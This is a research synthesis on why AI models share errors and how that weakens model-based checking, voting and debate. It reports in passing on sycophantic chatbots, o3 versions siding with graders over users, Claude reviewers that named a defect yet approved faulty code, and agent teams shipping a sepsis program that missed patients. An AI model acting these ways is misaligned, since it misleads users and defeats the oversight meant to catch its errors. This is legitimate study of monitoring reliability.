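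Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that advice from a chatbot brings people's decisions closer together. Their 1,510 American participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Each participant said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot tended to flatter, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the average gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the gap to grow. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, the gap barely shrank.

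On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate, so some of the convergence was probably towards the truth. That doesn't show whether a crowd of such people would be wiser, since individual estimates of distance also became more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the averages of two groups and did not measure whether people who had used the chatbot made the same mistakes.

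Political opinions did not converge in a similar experiment. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. In earlier studies where people discussed the same proposals with one another, both the spread of opinions and the gap between the parties shrank.

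But the conversations did shift average opinion on many of the proposals, and Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of the six models. People can remain as divided as before while a common influence acts on them all, as when advice moves every estimate by the same amount. Since most of the proposals have no agreed correct answer, the experiment can't show whether that influence led people towards the truth.

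In creative work, AI's effect on diversity seems to depend on what people use the model for. In an experiment described in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people's metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not when it only polished the wording of their own ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people who played a guessing game in groups that included AI agents made more unique guesses than people in all-human groups.

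Most of these experiments cover a single session, and repeated consultation might have a larger effect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated repeated consultation with artificial agents whose initial opinions came from an online debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an authority with access to the whole group's beliefs, then updated their own. Their opinions first formed two camps but were almost identical after 200 rounds. Because the agents were instructed to update on what the authority told them, the simulation shows the effect of such deference but doesn't measure how much people defer.

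The most direct test with real people used forecasts from the site Metaculus. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Over those months, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards what three language models later predicted. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once the analysis allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models was too small to distinguish from zero. Many forecasters may not yet have used a chatbot by February 2023, when the second set of forecasts began. The test also had only a 23% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one it estimated. Theodor Spiro, the paper's author, calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions.

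## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make the same mistakes even when they answer separately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found similar forecasting errors in three companies' models, suggests three reasons but doesn't test them: the models learned from much the same internet text, human ratings trained them towards similar habits, and they share a basic design. Some questions may also be hard for any model, or one model may have learned from another's answers. A record of shared errors doesn't show which of these is the cause. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one possible cause and keep the others the same.

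### Shared difficulty

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

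Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every program. All the programs then ran on the same million new tests.

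Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a mistake learned from a teacher at one university would not fully explain any of them.

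Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch the slips that only one person makes, leaving mostly faults that many people make. The experiment makes copying an unlikely cause but does not show which explanation is right.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models share more of their errors. A similar effect could help explain this, since developers check their models on many of the same public tests, but that is only a conjecture.

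Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why isolated teams can fail together. Imagine all the programmers who might have received the job, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two of these programmers at random and keep them apart, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

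probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, so programs written by isolated teams fail independently only in that case. The table shows how much the variance can matter when a single program fails on 1% of inputs.

| Where the failures fall | Two programs both fail | A majority of three fails |
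|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all inputs | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| On 10% of inputs, where 10% of programs fail | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| On 2% of inputs, where 50% of programs fail | 0.5% | 1% |
| On 1.25% of inputs, where 80% of programs fail | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the third row, a vote among three programs is no better than a single program, and in the fourth it is worse.

An input may be hard for one kind of programmer and easy for another. If we pick one programmer from group A and one from group B, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

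probability that both fail = (average of θ in A) × (average of θ in B) + covariance of the two θs

If the 2% of inputs that are hard for group A are all easy for group B, and vice versa, their two programs never fail together. So for language models, we have to ask why the same questions are hard for models from different companies.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models, running in five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly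 the same inputs.

The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been 173.

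Difficulty alone could have produced these results, since the students in the original experiment also shared mistakes in geometry. But the models had probably learned from much the same text, as Ron and colleagues acknowledge, so their experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of shared training text.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from the same model with programs from different models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions from different models raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Something in the models themselves must also contribute to shared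 failures, because if the problems' difficulty for any programmer were the only cause, it should not matter whether the solutions came from one model or several.

Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which suggests that difficulty partly explains the shared failures. The comparison is imperfect, because the measure rises with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

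### Shared training data

If many pages repeat a falsehood and few correct it, a model that predicts its training text well will repeat it too. Gaps can also cause shared errors. A model trained on little text about a subject has to guess from similar material, and two models with the same gap may guess alike.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning, but it has appeared in a number of research papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports one theory that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" was directly opposite "electron microscopy", and faulty digital processing may have joined them.

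Researchers from ADM+S, an Australian research centre, had language models continue snippets of the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Claude 3.5, a model from a different company. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, the researchers concluded that the phrase probably reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl, a free collection of billions of web pages that many developers use.

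This is good circumstantial evidence, but it isn't a controlled experiment. GPT-3 is much larger than GPT-2 and was trained on different text, and neither company publishes its full training data.

Futurism reports that researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a skin disease called bixonimania in 2024 and uploaded two fake studies of it. Within weeks, ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real. Because the researchers had made it up, the chatbots' shared error must have come from them, directly or indirectly. But a few weeks is a short time to train and release a new model, so the chatbots may have found the studies by searching the web. In that case, their shared evidence came from search results rather than training data.

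Companies rarely disclose their data, which makes it hard to measure directly how much training text developers share, so researchers have measured the overlap between public collections instead. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) combined seven collections of Arabic text and removed near-duplicates, which shrank the total by 41%. Of the distinct text that remained, about 30% had appeared in at least two collections. The figures for Turkish and Hindi were similar.

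The overlap varies greatly between collections. Removing duplicates left about 94% of the documents in one Arabic collection and 53% in another. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, a collection for training language models, came from an older one called C4. But C4's documents made up only 0.04% of another collection, although that collection and C4 both came from Common Crawl.

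Alrashed and Orabona also found that models learned better from text that several collections had kept. Developers who act on this finding will discard whatever only one collection contains, which will make their training data more alike.

Overlap between documents may not be what matters most, since two models can pick up the same falsehood from different pages. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of shared training data using simple prediction models trained on credit and census records. Two or three models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same records. Error rates were nearly identical either way, but the models usually failed together on more people when they had learned from the same sample.

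This is causal evidence, because only the overlap between the samples changed. But the effect was inconsistent, and it faded as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population are similar whether or not they overlap. So for models trained on trillions of words, sharing exact documents may matter less than learning from the same kind of text.

Data of a different kind may have a larger effect. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image-recognition models. They mostly used models that were right on 74% to 78% of images, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't distort the results. Models that differed only in their random starting weights made the most similar errors. Errors overlapped less when the models had different architectures, less again when they had different training objectives, and least when they had different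 data. One model trained in the usual way was right on 76.5% of images, and one trained very differently was right on 75.5%, but combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%. The models with different data often had different objectives too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, came closer to isolating the effect of training data. They trained small language models on 25 data sets and correlated how often the models refused the same harmful requests. The correlation was 0.98 for two copies of one pretraining run, 0.81 for separate runs on the same data and 0.78 for runs on different data. Changing both the run and the data therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the run alone. But all the models later received the same kind of safety training, which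 could have kept their refusals similar. The study also measured refusals rather than factual errors.

Other studies compare finished models, so they can show only correlations. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on the features of writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they handled well, but they misjudged the same features in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.9. Shared training text could explain this, but so could the difficulty of judging those features.

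Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared gaps in knowledge among 24 models. If some models lack a piece of knowledge that others have, each model should tend to get the questions that depend on it right or wrong together. Apart from differences in general skill, the strongest pattern Ali found was one small model's preference for certain answer letters. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern remained, which Ali linked partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models. This is evidence against large gaps that only some models have. It can't rule out a gap that all 24 share, because questions that every model gets wrong show no differences between models.

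### Distillation and shared ancestry

Distillation trains a model on its teacher's answers as if they were all correct. Goel and colleagues trained larger student models on the answers of small teachers, and separately on correct answers. Of the questions that a teacher got wrong but students got right after training on correct answers, students trained on the teacher's answers got 28% wrong. Since only the training answers differed, most of these errors probably came from the teacher.

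*TokenPrint* (2026) compares two models built on the same Llama base model, one of which had also gone through distillation. The distilled model's agreement with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on how to begin an answer was 0.10 higher than the other model's. The distilled model and DeepSeek-V3 share no weights, so the resemblance must have come through text. But this is only one pair of models, and similar openings don't show that models make the same mistakes.

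Distillation can even pass on traits that are not visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers, and it became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. They did not see this when the two models had different base models.

A short calculation shows why the common starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and a small change d then gives the teacher its fondness for owls. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

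s = η × JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether s points in the same direction as d, we multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results. The total is η × |Jd|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, the argument no longer holds.

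Companies that pretrain their own models start from different weights, so this hidden route probably explains little of what those models have in common. It could matter for models built on the same openly available base model. Ordinary distillation doesn't depend on shared starting weights, because any model can learn a wrong answer written in the text.

Sharing a base model does not always make errors more alike. In a second experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some models only on these photographs and built others on CLIP, a model trained on a much larger collection of images. After adjusting for individual error rates, they found that the models built on CLIP failed together less often than the models trained only on the celebrity photographs. They suspect that the latter had all learned the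 peculiarities of those photographs. The models built on CLIP failed together more often when the researchers left CLIP's weights unchanged than when they retrained them.

In *How Independent are Large Language Models?*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use "latent entanglement" to mean hidden dependence between models, which could come from shared pretraining data, distillation or similar post-training. One of their measures gives extra weight to easy questions that several models get wrong, because difficulty is less likely to explain those errors. They found widespread entanglement among 18 models from six families. But they compared finished models, so their results can't show how much each of the three causes contributes.

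### Shared reward signals

The reward in post-training often comes from a reward model, which developers train on raters' choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will favour the wrong answer. Two companies whose raters have the same weakness will push their models towards the same mistakes, even if the companies share no data.

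Developers usually also penalise the model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp((r1 − r2)/β), where r1 and r2 are the answers' rewards and β is the penalty's strength.

Suppose two companies' models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently. Training then multiplies by ten the odds that each model gives the answer its company's raters prefer. On 90% of questions, both companies' raters prefer the right answer, and each model's error rate falls from 20% to 2.4%. On the other 10%, both companies' raters prefer the wrong answer, and each model's error rate rises to 71%.

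Overall, each model is now wrong on 9.3% of questions, less than half as many as before. But the two models are wrong together on 5.2% of questions, up from 4%, and phi has risen from 0 to 0.51. When the models agree, the odds that they are right are 17 to 1, hardly better than the 16 to 1 before training. If their errors had stayed independent, the odds would have been 94 to 1.

Automatic checks can have the same effect if they share a flaw. For instance, software tests that omit an edge case will reward any program that fails only on that case.

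Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether combining several reward models would prevent a language model from exploiting their mistakes. In some groups, the reward models shared a pretraining run and differed only in later training, while in others each model had its own pretraining run. The groups with separate pretraining worked better, which is causal evidence that shared pretraining makes reward models err alike. But even these groups rewarded some bad answers, because all their members had similar flaws. The members had also learned from the same human comparisons, so separate pretraining did not remove every common cause of error.

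Jiang and colleagues' "Artificial Hivemind" study (2025) found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided human raters. Training on such rewards could therefore favour one answer where people would accept several. This might help explain why different companies' models gave similar metaphors for time, but the study compared finished models and did not test whether rewards caused the similarity. Post-training does not always reduce variety either, since newer models from most of the families that Wright and colleagues studied made more varied claims than older ones.

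Training on rewards can also teach a model to pursue the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

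Neither study measures whether models from different companies make the same errors. If several companies' models learn to give graders what they want, their mistakes will coincide only where the graders share weaknesses. Researchers could measure the effect directly by training copies of one base model on different reward signals and comparing the copies' factual errors.

### Do capable models converge on the truth?

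Perhaps capable models resemble one another because they all describe the same world. Two good maps of a city look alike even if the mapmakers never met. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as AI models improve, their internal representations are becoming more alike and converging on a shared statistical picture of reality.

Some evidence suggests that models develop similar internal features. *SharedSAE* (2026) matched patterns of internal activity across four language models, then strengthened each pattern in turn. Strengthening matched patterns made some of the same words more likely in different models, while strengthening mismatched patterns produced no overlap in words. This shows that the models process text in similar ways, but the similarity could come from the world or from their training text.

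Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, trained neural networks to develop internal representations that differed strongly from one another. The networks' errors became only slightly less consistent with one another. This is causal evidence that shared features contribute to shared errors, but it suggests that most of the overlap has other causes.

Two models that know a subject will agree because both are right. When both are wrong, the facts don't explain why they would choose the same wrong answer, yet the models in the HELM data did so far more often than chance. Something else must have led them to it, such as a tempting wrong option, a misconception common in the training text, or a habit that training rewarded.

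Convergence does help to explain the apparent errors that come from faulty answer keys, where good models agree on the true answer.

Models can also converge on a falsehood by reasoning well from the same misleading evidence, just as a large jury given misleading evidence reaches the ideal reading of it. The models have then converged on what the text implies rather than on how the world is. For example, models could only have learned of vegetative electron microscopy from text, because no such technique exists.

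## What shared errors do to error detection

Developers often have one language model check another's work. If the two disagree, someone can look again, but if they agree, usually nobody does. The second model therefore exposes an error only by disagreeing. When both models accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement, the claim passes as true.

### How often two checkers miss the same claim

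Let p1 and p2 be the checkers' miss rates, meaning the shares of false claims that each accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then, as Gorbett and colleagues set out,

false-agreement rate = p1p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

This is the formula for phi, rearranged to give the share of joint errors. The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have, and the second is what correlation adds. If one checker misses 10% of false claims and the other misses 5%, the first term is 0.5% and the square root is about 6.5%.

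| Error correlation | False claims that both miss | Share of the better checker's misses that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.3, which is lower than the average between Kohli's judges, both checkers miss the same error five times as often as they would if their misses were independent. At 0.69, the weaker checker misses everything the better one misses, so using both catches no more errors than using the better one alone.

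A less correlated checker isn't necessarily a better choice, because it may also be less accurate. If we replace the checker that misses 10% of false claims with one that misses 30%, and the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, about 2.5% of false claims still get past both checkers.

Two checkers that accept claims too readily will accept some of the same false claims, whatever the correlation between their errors. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60%, at least 30% of false claims must get past both.

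### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement between the 15 open models whose error correlations by family appeared earlier, which had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion adjustable weights. The five datasets included simple comparisons, popular misconceptions and opinions of films. For every claim, the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to answering "yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They compared these probabilities with the verdicts of their probes, which read the model's internal activity.

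Judged by their outputs, two models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims on average, largely because the models answered "yes" too often. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for accepting a claim until the outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did. False agreement fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

The probes did better because they were more accurate, not more independent. The overlap expected from independent errors was 9.3% for outputs and 5.4% for probes, and correlation added about 4 points to each. The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the outputs did not have. Even so, one probe exposed only about two fifths of a better probe's misses.

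Choosing a checker from another model family made little difference. Errors correlated less across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Two of the five families had only one model each, both with below-average accuracy, and these models could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, the correlation was still lower across families than within them, at 0.30 compared with 0.36 for the first kind of probe. The effect on false agreement is small because, by the formula, if two checkers each miss 21% of false claims, lowering their correlation by 0.07 reduces joint misses by only 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or 1.2 percentage points.

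False agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer can therefore learn far more by measuring a pair's false agreement than by knowing which companies built the models.

### Proving shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without this knowledge, that some shared errors exist. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on the false-agreement rate.

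Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. These six contradictions show that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, although it is actually 10%. In the other four, both checkers reject the true claim, so their answers are as consistent as those of two checkers that are right.

No other way of counting the same answers can raise the limit without further assumptions. If both checkers accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are the same whether they are both right or both wrong. A misconception shared by two models will therefore usually go undetected. For example, two models that have learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" could both accept the claim that the technique exists and reject the claim that it does not.

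The test is least useful for consistent checkers, the kind developers most want. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the tendency to say "yes", contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% of that between probes. On the three datasets with the most false agreement, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of outputs jointly accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. The method also depends on well-made opposites, because accepting both claims in a pair is not an error if both are true.

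### Finding the false claims that both accept

A lower limit doesn't identify which of the agreed claims are false, so Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that two probes had both accepted, using the internal activity of both models. On data like its training data, the detector ranked a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random.

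On datasets the detector had not seen, the 82% fell to between 64% and 66%, depending on the kind of probe. With one kind of probe, the ranking was worse than guessing in 67 of 428 such tests. These failures matter because a developer without labels for new data cannot retrain the detector on it.

A detector that used only the more informative model did slightly better than one that used both. Probes trained to separate true claims from false ones reached 90%, so the best way to find errors shared by weak readers was to use a stronger reader. Ranking claims by how close the less certain probe was to changing its answer reached 71% to 77%, which was better than the detector did on unfamiliar data. This ranking needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

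### When a model agrees with itself

A developer with only one model can ask it the same question many times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, Kaihua Ding used 265,000 answers to test how well this works. Fifty-three people had collected the answers for a graduate computer science course by asking versions of GPT-4.1 each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and from a mathematics competition.

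On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets of 50. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those sets, compared with 52% of all sets, so strong agreement was little reason to trust the most common answer more. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often, but when it did, its most common answer was wrong only 36% of the time.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave mostly the same wrong answer to everyone who asked, even though people had written their own prompts. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the orders on only 56% of them. On the rest, its choice depended partly on where an option stood in the list, so some of this consistency had little to do with science. A few answer keys may also have been wrong.

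GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained to reason at length, so the 48% is a poor guide to current models. Ding also ran a small check on three newer Claude models, asking each of 48 GPQA questions ten times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 20% and Opus 4.7 36%. Opus gave the most consistent answers but was slightly less accurate than Sonnet, just as GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than its smaller version. With so few questions, the differences between the Claude models are uncertain, but the check gives no reason to think that the most consistent model's agreement is the most reliable.

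Agreement was more useful for saving effort. In a simulation, Ding stopped requesting answers once they had settled, and this cut the number of answers by 60% without increasing the error rate.

### Checking answers from a similar model

The models in Gorbett's study judged claims that none of them had written. But when a model checks another model's answer, any errors in it are ones that the other model treated as plausible, and a similar checker may do the same. In Goel's study, model judges gave higher marks to models like themselves, which is consistent with this.

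Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker would improve a solver's accuracy if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. In the long run, this depends on the odds that an accepted answer is right:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

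The Bayes factor of a checker's approval is the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 87% of accepted answers are right. If the checker shares many of the solver's mistakes and accepts 70% of its wrong answers, only 66% of accepted answers are right. A checker's accuracy can hide this difference. When a solver is right 90% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also 90% accurate, but it catches no errors.

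In the experiments, models improved accuracy least when they checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from other models in their family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Even between families, the more a checker's solutions resembled a solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted.

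Training that improved two families' reasoning widened the gap, making their models worse at improving their own answers and better at improving those of other families. A shared blind spot is one explanation. Lu and colleagues found another, which is that a second check by the same model catches less if the model has already removed the errors it can recognise. Qwen3 models already stopped to check themselves in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

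The classification by family is also imperfect. Lu and colleagues treated DeepSeek's models as a separate family, although the ones they tested were built on Qwen models. Some of their cross-family pairs therefore had a common ancestor.

Checking also brought larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual subjects. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, without knowing how to solve it, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. If the solver and the checker both lack that knowledge, the checker can't catch the error.

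*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test in which four AI systems reviewed code that calculated an aircraft's fuel reserve using the wrong convention. The correct rule appears in published aviation guidelines but can't be worked out from the code, and none of the four came close to it. The test was small, its errors were planted, and two of the reviewers came from one model family. It still illustrates why checking code against an outside document can sometimes catch an error that another reviewer would miss.

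### Debate between similar models

Debate might expose errors that voting alone would miss. In a typical set-up, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers and then vote. This helps only if at least one model raises a sound objection and the others can distinguish it from an unsound one.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat debate whether a text supported a claim. One played a sceptic, one an advocate and one an expert in the subject. Across six datasets, their errors correlated at 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert. The formula for the effective number of judges gives about 1.3 for the three. Some datasets were much harder than others, which raises correlations when their results are combined. Within single datasets,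 the correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98.

The second round of debate mostly repeated arguments from the first. Ji also tried seven revised sets of instructions, but the panel failed to get 49 of the 120 test claims right under the original instructions or any revision. The best revision corrected seven results, all on claims where the panel had previously abstained. Since Ji compared the panel with a different single model, the experiment can't show how much the debate itself helped.

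Debate can also replace independent errors with shared ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put ten copies of a small model in each debate. In the most extreme case, the copies adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time. Agreement within a team rose as high as 90.1%, but debate was no more accurate than letting each copy revise its answer alone, and it required the models to process two to three times as much text.

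*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the models reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a model gave the right answer but the final decision did not adopt it.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) proposes mixing different models as a remedy. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested this with 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This supports the idea that different models catch more of one another's errors, though a mixed team may also contain a stronger model that corrects the rest.

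Debate was still not worth the computation it took. Three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so Ferreira and colleagues compared each mixed team with a simple vote among nine independent answers from the same models. The vote was one percentage point more accurate on average. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise found that majority voting generally performed about as well as debate, even when the debaters had different roles. The benefit came from having answers from different models, which a vote could use without any discussion.

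Telling models to disagree more doesn't solve the problem either. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate political and social questions in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. Depending on the team, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in debates between two models, a model changed its answer in only about 5% of turns, whether its opponent was a copy of itself or came from another family. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the models should have changed their minds. An objection made on instruction is evidence of an error only if the model is more likely to make it when the claim is false than when it is true.

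### Noticing an error without reporting it

So far, a miss has meant that a checker believes a false claim. A checker may also notice a problem and let it pass. Suppose two independent checkers each notice 90% of false claims. If they object to every one they notice, both miss only 1% of false claims. If each objects to only half of those it notices, each misses 55%, and both miss 30%.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found such cases when Claude models reviewed faulty changes to software. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but approved the change. Haiku accepted 28 faulty changes at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews had named the actual defect. The study did not determine why the models approved these changes, though a reviewer may, for example, have thought the defect unimportant.

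In a team, each member may also leave a problem for someone else to handle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents, models that can carry out tasks such as writing and running code.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no program could do both. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager divided it among eight programmers, and all nine agents ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points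 lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two other Claude models.

Correlated error can't easily explain this gap, because the single agent was the same model as the team's members. A model unable to recognise the danger should have missed it when working alone too. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all five models, single agents outperformed teams by 24 points, but by only 4 points after statistical adjustment for testing, discovery and attempted repairs.

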